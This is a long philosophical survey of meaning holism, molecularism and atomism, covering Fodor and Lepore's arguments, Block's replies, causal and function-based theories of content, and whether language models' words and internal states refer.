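In the weak version ∃q comes after ∀x, so q can be a different proposition for each thinker, whereas in the strong version ∃q comes first, so q must be the same for every thinker. Strong anatomism implies weak anatomism, but the reverse doesn't hold, just as everyone at a long dinner table can sit next to someone without there being one guest whom everyone sits next to.

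Only strong anatomism requires a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. On this view, anyone who believes p must also hold certain specific beliefs, so its defenders, like molecularists, must explain why "squirrels are animals" is one of them and "squirrels bury acorns" is not. Weak anatomism requires only that anyone who believes p have some other beliefs, whichever they are. A zoologist might believe that squirrels are rodents, while a small child knows only that they live in the park and steal food. Both meet the requirement, and none of these beliefs needs a special status.

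David Lewis's proposal about the word "if", which Block describes, shows how a weak requirement could work. Suppose that three inferences, A, B and C, are closely tied to the meaning of "if". Lewis would say that a word means "if" as long as it fits most of them. One speaker might accept A and B and another B and C, and both would mean "if", although no single inference is compulsory. Someone still has to explain why A, B and C are the relevant inferences, but an inference can be relevant without being true by meaning.

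The fallacy is to argue for the weak claim and then treat the strong one as established. Plausibly, nobody could believe that squirrels climb trees and believe nothing else. Someone who accepts this may then ask which other beliefs a person must have, find no principled place to draw the line, and conclude that a person must have all of them. But that question has an answer only if strong anatomism is true. Davidson, whom the book treats as a leading holist, seems to have avoided the mistake. Ludwig quotes him as saying that there are "good reasons for not insisting on any particular list of beliefs", even though he thought that any belief requires endlessly many others.

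The argument for holism that Fodor and Lepore considered best runs into this problem. It concerns an ordinary believer called Smith, and Lepore concedes that they had trouble finding a holist who had actually put it forward.

1. Being one of Smith's beliefs is an anatomic property.
2. There is no principled difference between the propositions that Smith must believe in order to believe p and those that he need not.
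3. So being one of Smith's beliefs is a holistic property.

By the book's official definition, premise 1 means only that if Smith has one belief, he has at least one more. This is unrelated to premise 2, which is about particular propositions that Smith must believe. LePore therefore replaces premise 1 with strong anatomism, the claim that for every p, there is a particular q that Smith must believe in order to believe p. He then reads "no principled difference" as meaning that all propositions are alike in whether Smith must believe them. The argument is now valid, but it implies that if Smith believes anything, he believes every proposition, so at least one of the premises must be false.

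A defender could read premise 2 more mildly, as the claim only that the line is blurred. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, just as a blurred line between bald and hairy men doesn't make everyone bald. So premise 2 is either too strong to believe or too weak to support the conclusion. LePore ends up supposing that he and Fodor didn't help holists by giving them this argument.

### Objections to the framing

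Ludwig complains that Fodor and Lepore's definition of holism, which concerns only how many things have content, doesn't match what they attack. A population in which everyone had the same thousand beliefs would satisfy the definition, but nobody in it would have trouble agreeing, communicating or sharing psychological laws. The trouble comes from making each content depend on all the others. Later in the book, Fodor and Lepore say that their definition has two readings, which correspond to weak and strong anatomism, and that holists must intend the strong one. Ludwig agrees that the weak reading is too weak to be holism, since it doesn't restrict which contents a thinker must have. But he thinks neither is a reading of the definition, which concerns only having content and not which contents are had.

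Louise Antony objects that the framing conflates what fixes a content with what a mind needs in order to have a state with that content. For example, no creature could detect democracies just by looking. It would have to infer that a country is a democracy from facts about things like elections and courts, which takes other concepts, so there couldn't be a mind whose only concept was *democracy*. But the concept might have its content simply because it responds to democracies, and the inferences might only be how it does so. Someone who held this view would deny that there could be a mind with one thought, but would agree with atomists about what fixes content. Fodor and Lepore's question about one-thought minds therefore can't distinguish this view from molecularism or holism.

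This seems to be a serious problem for the book's terms, because much of the intuitive resistance to atomism comes from examples like *democracy*. If Antony is right, these examples show that having a concept often requires having others, which an atomist about content can accept.

Ludwig also thinks that the strongest form of holism contradicts itself. He says that two descriptions of what John believes pick out two beliefs, rather than one, if and only if it is possible to have one of the beliefs without the other. Believing that something is a giraffe may require believing that it is an animal, but these are still two beliefs, because one can believe that something is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe. According to the strongest form of holism, nobody could have any one of John's beliefs without having all the rest. By Ludwig's test, then, John has only one belief, but holists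 also say that every believer has many.

Holists often picture beliefs as nodes in a network, which makes them look easy to count. Ludwig replies that this picture assumes a way to tell the nodes apart without relying on their contents, which is what it needs to explain. But a holist could question whether two beliefs are distinct only if someone could have one without the other. John believes that squirrels climb trees, which is true, and that sponges are plants, which is false. One belief can't be both true and false, so these are two beliefs even if no one could have just one of them.

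### What instability would cost

Suppose that Ani accepts the sentence "squirrels are harmless". When she takes something to be a squirrel, she infers that it is harmless. Then a squirrel bites her. If every inference counts towards content, and every change in those inferences changes the content, the following happens:

1. On Monday Ani infers "harmless" from "squirrel", and this inference helps to fix the content of both concepts.
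2. On Tuesday, after the bite, she stops making the inference.
3. So neither concept has the content it had on Monday.
4. So when she rejects "squirrels are harmless" on Tuesday, she is not rejecting what she accepted on Monday.
5. So there is nothing that she believed on Monday and disbelieves on Tuesday, and she hasn't changed her mind.

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, presents this argument using the sentence "rattling snakes are dangerous". He calls the argument "the Old Hat" because it was already familiar when Fodor and Lepore wrote.

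The same problem affects the reasoning that led Ani to her new view. She reasoned that the squirrel bit her, that nothing that bites is harmless, and that therefore not all squirrels are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this kind of holism nobody can validly infer anything new. Once Ani accepts a conclusion she didn't already believe, her words no longer mean what they meant in the premises. If she goes over the argument again on Wednesday, it will be valid, but by then she already believes the conclusion.

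Suppose that Sanjay still says that squirrels are harmless. He and Ani appear to disagree, but since their words differ in content, he isn't affirming what she denies. Agreement is nearly as difficult. Ani's mother also thinks that squirrels bite, but she knows that sponges are animals and Ani doesn't, so they don't quite share a belief about squirrels either. And if Ani tells Sanjay about the bite, he can understand exactly what she means only if he already has all of her beliefs, in which case she is telling him nothing new.

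Dummett objected that holism also makes language learning puzzling, because if the meaning of each word depends on all the rest, a child can't learn any part of the language until she has learned the whole of it. A holist can answer that the child passes through a series of small private languages, fully mastering each one, rather than learning a single language bit by bit. This explains how she can start, but it means she speaks a different language from her parents until she has finished learning, and probably afterwards too. LePore adds that holism conflicts with scientific realism. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because if the content of "mass" changes with every change in physics, a new theory can't correct an old one about the same thing.

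None of this shows that holism is false. A holist might accept that people never strictly change their minds, and try to explain why they seem to. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, grants that holism has these problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice. The most popular way to do this is to say that Ani's Monday and Tuesday contents are similar enough. Fodor and Lepore attack this proposal separately. For Block, whether two people disagree depends on what their beliefs refer to, rather than on the beliefs' holistic narrow content.

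A holist who thinks that content depends on inferences in the way that an election result depends on votes could also accept the first two steps but reject step 3, denying that the content has changed. But this holist needs to say which differences in inference do change content. Until then, it is hard to tell how much ordinary disagreement the view preserves.

### Laws about belief

Psychology seems to contain generalizations about particular beliefs, for example that believing one is in immediate danger causes the body to release adrenalin. Fodor and Lepore argue that holism rules these out. If no two people ever have beliefs with the same content, there is no such thing as *the* belief that one is in immediate danger, and the supposed law covers at most one person at one moment. Ludwig accepts much of this, but points out that beliefs could still have content, though it would not be what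 we thought it was and we would have to do psychology in some other way.

Block replies that good laws don't need to name particular contents. They can quantify over them instead, as in this candidate:

For any action a and any goal g, if a person wants g and believes that a is required for g, then that person will try to do a.

This law could apply to everyone even if no two people ever had exactly the same goal, just as a law relating force, mass and acceleration would apply to every object even if no two objects had exactly the same mass. The law does require the g that a person wants to be the same as the g in her belief about how to get it. But holism allows these two states to share content, because they belong to one mind at one time.

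Block goes further and suggests that the generalization about danger was never a good candidate for a law. He compares it to "large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below". This is true, and physics explains it, but no physicist would call it a law of physics. Psychologists may have to work the way people do when they explain a computer. Exact laws describe how one total state of a computer leads to the next, although any given total state will hardly ever occur twice. People can also give rougher accounts of how the machine works, which aren't laws.

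This is a good reply to the claim that holism makes psychological laws impossible. It is less successful at recovering actual psychology, because most of what psychologists find out about fear, thirst or prejudice concerns particular kinds of content. Even if the adrenalin generalization isn't a law, it is true of a great many people, and a holist needs to explain why beliefs with different contents so reliably have the same effect. The comparison with rocks suggests that these beliefs are alike in some relevant way, so the reply eventually relies on similarity.

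The other difficulty is that contents may change over time. A person first wants g and believes that a is required for it, and then tries to do a. On Ludwig's version of the strongest holism, forming an intention to do a changes the content of all her thoughts. The a she intends to do is then not strictly the a she believed was required, so the law fails even within one mind. Holists who want to keep Block's laws therefore need contents to last at least long enough for someone to act on them.

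### Pet fish and the principle of compositionality

Fodor and Lepore's other main argument is closer to an attempted refutation. They gave it in the article *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991) and again in the book. It relies on *compositionality*, the principle that the meanings of a complex expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. The main reason to believe this is that people understand sentences that are new to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television". English speakers understand this sentence without being taught what it means, because they know the words and can see how they fit together. Similarly, anyone who understands "dogs chase cars" and "cats eat mice" also understands "dogs eat mice".

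Inferential roles don't seem to behave like this. From "Bubbles is a pet fish" one can usually infer "Bubbles weighs less than three ounces". One can't infer this from "Bubbles is a pet", since Bubbles might be a Labrador, or from "Bubbles is a fish", since Bubbles might be a tuna. So the inference belongs to the role of "pet fish" but apparently doesn't come from the roles of "pet" and "fish". The argument is then:

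1. Meanings are compositional.
2. Inferential roles are not compositional.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

Some inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown", do carry over from parts to wholes. Fodor and Lepore think this one does so because it is analytic. A defender of inferential roles might therefore count only analytic inferences towards meaning. As Boghossian (1993) describes the choice in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, someone who counts all inferences gives up compositionality, while someone who counts only analytic ones has to accept the analytic-synthetic distinction, which, according to Fodor and Lepore, practically everybody now rejects.

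Block denies premise 2. From "Bubbles is a pet" one can infer "Bubbles weighs less than three ounces *if* Bubbles is a fish". If this conditional inference belongs to the role of "pet", then the roles of "pet" and "fish" together give the inference about pet fish. A holist counts every inference, including this one. Only someone who has already rejected holism could object to including it, so the argument can't be an independent reason to reject holism.

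Block also explains how to build the roles. The role of a sentence is an ordered pair, consisting of the set of inferences that lead to the sentence and the set that lead from it. The role of a word is the set of the roles of all the sentences in which it occurs. The role of "pet" will then contain the role of "Bubbles is a pet fish", and one can recover the sentence's role by looking it up.

The same reply works for probabilities. Fodor and Lepore used an example about brown cows, which Block restates with snakes. Most snakes are harmless, and so are most things that rattle, but a rattling snake is probably dangerous. Fodor and Lepore concluded from such cases that the meaning of a combined phrase can't come from the meanings of its parts. But on the theory they were criticizing, the meaning of "this snake is dangerous" includes how probable it is given any other sentence, such as "this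 is rattling", so it already contains the information about rattling snakes.

Fodor and Lepore answer that including all inferences makes all of them analytic, which they call "perfectly mad". If all inferences were analytic, Ani's belief that sponges are plants would be true by meaning. But Boghossian points out that it is easy to confuse a valid inference with one a person regards as valid. Even if Ani's concept *sponge* requires her to treat "that is a plant" as following from "that is a sponge", it doesn't follow that sponges are plants. Block also notes that Fodor and Lepore accept the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" as analytic, so they can't reject the idea of analyticity as confused. They can only say that being dangerous is not part of what "rattling snake" means, which is the point they and the holist dispute.

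Boghossian also objects to the other half of the choice. Fodor and Lepore believe that there are facts about what words mean, so there should also be facts about whether two words mean the same. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" do, the inference from one to the other is valid because of logic and meaning alone, and so it is analytic. It is therefore hard for anyone as realist about meaning as Fodor and Lepore to say that nothing is analytic. Boghossian agrees with Block that holistic roles are compositional, but still rejects holism because of the problems about changing one's mind, translation and psychological laws.

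So Block's reply defeats the argument as Fodor and Lepore stated it. But it succeeds partly because compositionality is very easy to satisfy when it requires only that some function leads from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary language in which "le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "le chat aboie" means that the cat dances, and "le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. As long as the language has no synonyms, there is a function from the parts to these meanings, but nobody could use it to work out a new sentence. Block's construction has a similar drawback. A person who knew the full role of "pet" would already know the role of every sentence about pet fish, so her knowledge of the word can't explain how she came to understand those sentences.

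Block accepts this. He distinguishes compositionality in a theory of meaning from compositionality in how people represent and combine meanings, and says that only the second could explain why people understand new sentences. He thinks a theory of meaning doesn't have to explain this, and that other respectable theories of meaning don't either. This is a fair defence against refutation. But Block recommended inferential roles as part of psychology, and understanding new sentences is one of the main things a psychology of language has to explain. A child who knows what pets are and what fish are can understand "pet fish" before she has any idea how much a goldfish weighs, and a holist needs to explain how.

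Robert Brandom gives up compositionality. On his view, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of expressions at the next level down in complexity, which can include expressions that aren't among its parts. Brandom calls such a theory fully *recursive* because one can start from the simplest expressions and work up to the meaning of any sentence, one level at a time. He argues that this is enough to explain how people learn languages and why they understand new combinations of familiar words. His argument gives a reason to doubt Fodor and Lepore's first premise, which requires that meanings *must* be compositional, not just that a compositional language would be easier to learn. It is less clear whether real speakers could learn a language in Brandom's way, because to understand one new sentence they might need to know the meanings of many expressions that don't occur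 in it.

Jason Stanley argues that linguists have explained a great deal about how sentences work by assigning to "dog" something like the set of dogs, and that nobody has got nearly as far by assigning sets of inferences. This is an advantage of the first approach, but it may be only weak evidence against holism about thought. Block points out that linguists study how the meanings of words fit together, and can mostly do so without deciding what gives words those meanings. The word "dog" could stand for the set of dogs because of a direct link to dogs, or because of everything a speaker believes.

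### Room for the rival views

Even if the book is right that holism is unproven and has serious drawbacks, molecularists still have to say which connections count. They sometimes argue from cases. If Sanjay stops thinking of bachelors as frustrated, "bachelor" seems to mean what it did before, so the link to frustration apparently isn't part of its meaning. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, shows why this doesn't follow. A link can help to fix a meaning even if changing that link alone leaves the meaning the same, just as a vote can help to decide an election even if changing that vote alone leaves the result the same. Yen concludes that molecularists need a principled reason for leaving connections out, and can't get one just by observing that some changes of belief make no difference. A moderate holist can use the same point to say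 that all the connections count and that most changes in them still leave the content the same.

Atomism isn't true by default either. Fodor had a theory of how a concept could get its content from a causal link to things in the world, but the book doesn't rest its case on that theory, and LePore was far from convinced by it. He found extreme holism implausible, because not everything he believed about French literary critics seemed relevant to his concept of them. But at first sight, and perhaps on reflection too, he found atomism incredible and molecularism fairly reasonable. He had trouble taking seriously the idea that a mind could have the concept of DNA and no other concept from biology, or that a mind's only thought could be that all French literary critics are holists.

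## Atomism: content fixed by links to the world

Fodor held that a thought is about cows because of a lawlike causal connection between cows and a symbol in the thinker's head. He and Lepore left this theory of content out of their case against holism.

### Informational semantics

Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a stump indicate the age of the tree, without anyone having agreed that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern attempt to base a theory of mental content on such cases to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, so resemblance can't be what makes it a picture of Judy and not of Trudy. It seems to be a picture of Judy because she, and not Trudy, helped in the right way to cause it. In 1981 Fred Dretske developed the idea using the mathematical theory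 of information, and theories of this kind are now called *informational semantics*.

Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, gives the basic version of the theory. Symbols of type A carry information about Bs if and only if the generalization "Bs cause As" is true and would also hold for Bs nobody has met yet. Suppose Ani thinks about cows using a mental symbol, COW. COW carries information about cows if cows reliably cause it to occur in her mind. The theory is atomist because we can describe this connection without mentioning any of Ani's other concepts.

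Causal theorists also want to explain content using only things that have no content themselves. If they said that COW is about cows because Ani intends it to be, they would then have to explain what makes her intention about cows.

### The disjunction problem

Smoke is never mistaken, but people are, and the basic version leaves no room for this. Suppose that on dark nights, horses at the far end of a field also cause COW in Ani. There are two ways to describe her:

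- COW means *cow*, and on dark nights she sometimes makes a mistake.
- COW means *cow or horse on a dark night*, and she is right every time.

The causal facts fit both descriptions. One could add any other cause of COW to the list in the same way, and then Ani could never be wrong about anything. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a content of the form "A or B" is a disjunction. The extra causes needn't look like cows. A dose of LSD might trigger COW, and so might the question "What kind of animal is sometimes named Bessie?" And whenever Ani sees a cow, the cow causes COW through a pattern on her retina, so why isn't COW about retinal patterns?

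Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear head. This excludes the horses and the LSD, but not Bessie or the retinal patterns, which also cause COW in normal conditions. Fodor also asked why COW should keep its daytime meaning after dark, since one could just as well say that it means *cow* by day and *cow or horse* by night.

### Asymmetric dependence

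Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, was that horses cause COW only because cows do, and not the other way round. Adapted from Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, his theory is that COW means *cow* if:

1. There is a lawlike connection between cows and COW.
2. If anything else has a lawlike connection with COW, that connection depends on the one between cows and COW, and the one between cows and COW does not depend on it.
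3. Things other than cows do sometimes cause COW.

If cows no longer brought COW to Ani's mind, horses on dark nights would presumably stop doing so too, because they only did it by looking like cows. If the horse connection were broken instead, perhaps by a floodlight, cows would still cause COW. The horse connection therefore depends on the cow connection, but not the other way around, so COW means *cow* and Ani is wrong about the horse.

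The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise a dog's salivation might count as meaning *food*, since Pavlov's bell came to cause it only because food already did. The theory also states only a sufficient condition for content, so it allows that some symbols get their content in another way.

Several objections describe cases where the dependence seems not to hold. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa point out that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger COW whether or not cows could. That violates condition 2, and an electrode could do the same with nearly every symbol in anyone's head. Another objection concerns retinal patterns. If cows caused COW through just one pattern, the cow connection would depend on the pattern connection, and COW would mean the pattern. But cows cause COW through many sights and sounds, and Ani could lose any one without losing the rest. There may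 then be no single connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory would give COW no content. The dependence can also run both ways when nobody can tell two things apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, neither could have caused JADE unless the other did too.

The most serious objection is that the theory takes content for granted. On Fodor's theory, horses can make certain neurons fire only because cows can. The obvious explanation is that this pattern of firing means *cow*, and that Ani mistakes horses for cows. But this uses the meaning of COW to explain the dependence, which was supposed to explain the meaning. Fodor can state the dependence without presupposing content, since his conditions mention only laws and causes, but he lacks a reason to think they hold that doesn't start from what COW means. He could say that Ani recognizes cows by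 features that horses share in poor light. But then both connections seem to depend on the one between those shared features and COW, which is the problem about retinal patterns again.

### Minds with one belief

If a single connection to the world is enough for content, a creature could in principle think about cows and about nothing else. The main reply is that people need other knowledge to detect things. Robert Cummins argued in 1997 that to detect dogs, a person has to know, for example, that dogs have tails, fur and four legs, and that to know this she must already be able to think about tails, fur and legs. Protons are a more extreme case, because nobody sees them. They cause PROTON in a physicist only because she understands her instruments and has a theory that relates their readings to particles.

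Atomists answer that the theory keeps the connection in place without being part of the content. The pointer on a fuel gauge indicates how much fuel is left. It does this by means of a float and some wiring, but it doesn't indicate anything about floats or wires, and a mechanic could replace them with a different mechanism without changing what the pointer indicates. Similarly, two physicists with different instruments and different theories can both be detecting protons. Fodor extended this to people who can't tell elms from beeches. They rely on experts, and he counted this reliance as one more mechanism that connects ELM to elms. (Aydede thinks that this extension fails.)

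This is a good answer about content, and it explains how Ani and Sanjay can share a concept despite their differences over sponges. It gives less support to the idea that a mind could have just one belief. If only a theory could connect PROTON to protons, anyone with PROTON would need many other concepts, as Antony suggested about *democracy*. Fodor can say only that the nature of content doesn't rule out a creature with a built-in proton detector. Some detectors do seem to work without a theory, such as the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. So a mind might begin with a few of these and build its theories from them, which would also answer Cummins.

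Leaving a person's other beliefs out of content raises another problem, which Bilgrami illustrates with Saul Kripke's puzzle about Pierre. Pierre grows up in Paris and learns from his nanny that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and concludes that "London is not pretty", without realizing that this is the city he heard about as a child. If the meaning of a concept is just what it refers to, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, although he is perfectly logical. Fodor replied that Pierre has two different mental symbols, LONDRES and LONDON, with the same content.

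But what makes them two symbols? In another of Kripke's cases, someone hears about Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and doesn't realize they are the same man. He uses one name for both, and Bilgrami argues that we credit him with two symbols because he fails to make certain inferences. So inferential role, which Fodor had excluded from content, determines how many symbols there are. Fodor could answer that this failure is only evidence of two symbols, and that facts about the brain make them two. Bilgrami thinks this would require kinds of thought to match kinds of brain state, and Fodor elsewhere denies that they do.

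### Evolution, learning and Swampman

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Dretske proposed that a state's content depends on its function. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so people could use the same column as a pressure gauge. It indicates temperature because that is its function. People give thermometers their functions, but natural selection can give a function to a heart or a neuron. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often, and their offspring inherit the neurons. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs, so it is an error if they fire in response to a fox.

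This account can still be atomist, though it gives the rest of the system a larger role in fixing content. The neurons have their function only because they make the rabbit freeze. But freezing has no content, so the content of the neurons' firing doesn't depend on any other content.

The disjunction problem returns here in a new form. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well, so the neurons' function could equally be to register things that look like dogs. Millikan and Neander reply that the neurons help because dogs eat rabbits, and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar objected that on this reasoning the content should be something like *predator*. In the discussion of Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan raises a version of the problem from Quine, that whatever relation a state has to cows, it also has to undetached parts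 of cows. Dan Ryder answers that biologists and physicists face the same choice and make it without trouble. Electrons are attracted to protons, not to undetached parts of protons, and the best explanation of why a visual system evolved will mention whole objects. This seems a fair answer to Quine's version, but it doesn't help to choose between *dog* and *predator*, since biologists could reasonably use either.

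Natural selection is also unlikely to have supplied neurons for skyscrapers or film stars. Dretske therefore appealed to learning. A teacher trains Ani until COW responds only to cows, and if a horse triggers COW after that, Ani has made an error. Fodor objected that a horse on a dark night would also have triggered COW during the training if one had come along. So perhaps Ani learned *cow or horse on a dark night*. Appealing to the teacher's intention that Ani learn *cow* doesn't help, because that intention already has content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

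Davidson's story of Swampman is the best-known objection to making content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on these theories his states have no functions and therefore no content. Defenders of these theories usually accept this conclusion. Fodor thought it plainly wrong, because Swampman would react to water and cows exactly as Davidson would, and "it's the counterfactuals that count for content".

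Aydede shows that relying only on dispositions gives Fodor trouble with Twin Earth. Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same dispositions, so they should mean the same by "water", namely *H2O or XYZ*. Fodor replied that XYZ is physically impossible, and that where a look-alike substance is possible, it doesn't count if the person could never actually get to it. But nobody could get to a unicorn either, and Fodor wanted UNICORN to mean *unicorn* because of how it would respond to unicorns if there were any. Theories based on history agree with most people's judgments about Twin Earth but not about Swampman, and Fodor's theory does the reverse. Aydede thinks we should perhaps accept the disjunctive content. That is more attractive if one mainly wants to explain behaviour, since Oscar and his twin behave alike.

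### Unicorns, "unless" and "of"

Unicorns raise a second difficulty for Fodor. Neither "unicorn" nor "griffin" refers to anything, so a theory on which meaning is only reference seems to give them the same meaning. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Minds without Meanings* (2015) that we may be wrong to think the two words differ in meaning. In a review of the book, Frank Jackson replies that people who believed in unicorns and people who believed in griffins were making different claims, and that we have different reasons for rejecting them. He suggests that each word could refer to a property, such as being a unicorn, whether or not anything has it. But he wonders how much this would differ from the traditional view that words have senses as well as referents.

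Words like "unless" are harder for causal theories to explain, because they don't refer to anything in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "+" and the sign for negation, which stand for abstract functions that can't cause anything. Causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary, and that such symbols get their content in another way, perhaps from inferential role. This works quite well for "unless". Someone who accepts "the squirrel will stay unless the dog barks" and learns that the dog won't bark should infer that the squirrel will stay, and a person who never made inferences like this wouldn't mean *unless*. "Of" has no such inference. A tail *of* a squirrel is part of the squirrel, a cup *of* tea contains tea, and the city *of* Paris is Paris. An atomist could say that "of" marks a way of combining concepts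 and doesn't itself express a concept.

These exceptions are few but important. If the content of NOT depends on inferences, a mind could not have the belief that squirrels don't lay eggs as its only belief. Atomism would then be a theory of concepts like *squirrel* and *cow*, and something closer to molecularism would be true of the logical words that connect them.

### What the words of a language model refer to

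A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with cows. It is connected to them only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text and have seen cows, but some philosophers think this is enough for the model's internal states to be about cows.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words a language model produces refer to things in the world. They compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke reads that sentence in a very short article and sends it to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because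 he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

Suppose that a model is trained on the same article and produces the same sentence. Sceptics say that a model receives only the shapes of words, and that shapes don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in the training text have histories, which can determine what the words refer to even if the user knows nothing about those histories. They also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would presumably accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

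Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, which small children have and ants don't, and they don't settle whether models have it. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models don't. They cite Kripke, who held that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, because he doesn't intend to. They add that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle whether "bat" on a given occasion means the animal or the sports equipment, and that a model encodes both with the same vector. This last point holds only for the vector that enters the network, because later layers adjust it to the surrounding text, as they do for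 "squirrel" when it is a verb. Their broader objection still stands, since adjusting to context may not amount to intending anything.

### Whether training gives internal states a function

Even if a model's words refer, its internal states might not be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply function-based theories to these states. On their account, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have favoured the state because it carries that information. They think the first requirement is easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because of what others have told them, and a model similarly learns from what people have written.

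The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model is at first trained only to predict the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which developers adjust the model to suit human preferences. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Internal states that help the model to be accurate persist because they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make mistakes, just as the rabbit can freeze at a fox.

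More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text is sometimes enough. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, developed internal states that correspond to which player holds each square. When researchers altered one of these states, as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited areas, since few subjects have rules as strict as those of a board game.

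The argument from preferences depends on judges who reward truth, but real judges reward what they believe is true. If a judge shares Ani's view that sponges are plants, training will favour states that help the model to agree with her. It is then unclear whether the function of these states is to track the facts or to track what judges think. This is the problem of dogs and their look-alikes again, and it has practical consequences when the judges are wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exactly which content a state has as misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations. But a scientist who wanted to predict what a model would do when its judges were mistaken would need to know which function its states had.

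The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), still maintains that models can meet both requirements without images or a body. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that a direct connection to things in the world is what matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their case in a 2026 blog post, one reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple automatic controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably accept that a controller has very simple content, because they don't claim that having content amounts to understanding anything. If they did accept this, having content would be much less of an achievement.

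Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept a version of the Swampman conclusion for models. They hold that if an untrained model by chance had exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would be about nothing, even though it would give the same answers. The states of an ordinary copy of a trained model are presumably about something, since its weights come from the original's training.

If history fixes content, then training a model on new documents about koalas doesn't undo whatever connected some of its states to squirrels, so those states could keep their content. But the new training is also a selection process, and it might give an old state a new function. The original content also need not have been *squirrel*. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't correspond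 to any human concept.

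## Middle positions: only some connections fix content

Atomists have trouble with words like "not" and "unless", whose content seems to consist in the inferences we draw with them. Holists have trouble explaining how someone can change her mind about squirrels if every change in belief also changes her concept of a squirrel. Some philosophers want inferences to help fix content without every difference in belief changing it. Molecularists hold that only a few inferences fix content. Others let all of a person's beliefs affect content and look for stability elsewhere, for example in what her concepts refer to.

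### Which inferences a concept requires

A molecularist needs a rule on which "squirrels are animals" helps fix the content of *squirrel* and "squirrels bury acorns" does not. Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, she must find the inferences between "p and q" and its two parts compelling, and not because she worked them out from something else. This test excludes "squirrels bury acorns", since people learn that from books or by watching squirrels. But it may also exclude "squirrels are animals", which most people probably learned from a parent or a picture book. The remaining connections may be too few to give *cat* and *dog* different contents.

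Michael Devitt looks instead at why people ascribe contents to one another, which is to explain and predict behaviour and to learn about the world from what others believe. On his view, an inference helps constitute a content if ascriptions must take account of it to serve these purposes. Devitt had earlier defended a causal theory, on which a word refers to the kind of thing that people originally named with it. But whoever first pointed at a squirrel and said "squirrel" was also pointing at a rodent and a mammal, so she needed some further thought about which kind she was naming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* give Devitt's change of view as an example of how causal theories tend towards molecularism. Devitt's rule is attractive because it doesn't require any inference to be true by meaning. But it is hard to see why it would pick out the same few inferences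 every time. We need Ani's belief that squirrels eat nuts to explain why she puts nuts out for them, but a different belief to explain why she locks the attic.

Elisabeth Pacherie argues in *Holophobia* that Quine's attack on analytic truths matters less to psychology than Fodor supposed. Even if no inference is true by meaning, a mind might treat some inferences as though they were, and these could be the ones that fix content. Ani, for example, might give up nearly any other belief before she gave up "squirrels are animals". But people might treat different inferences this way. If Ani treats "sponges are plants" as beyond question and Sanjay doesn't, they have different concepts of sponges. A difference in that one concept would be tolerable, but *sponge* would then be tied to *plant*, which is presumably tied to other concepts, and even a few links per concept can connect most of a mind.

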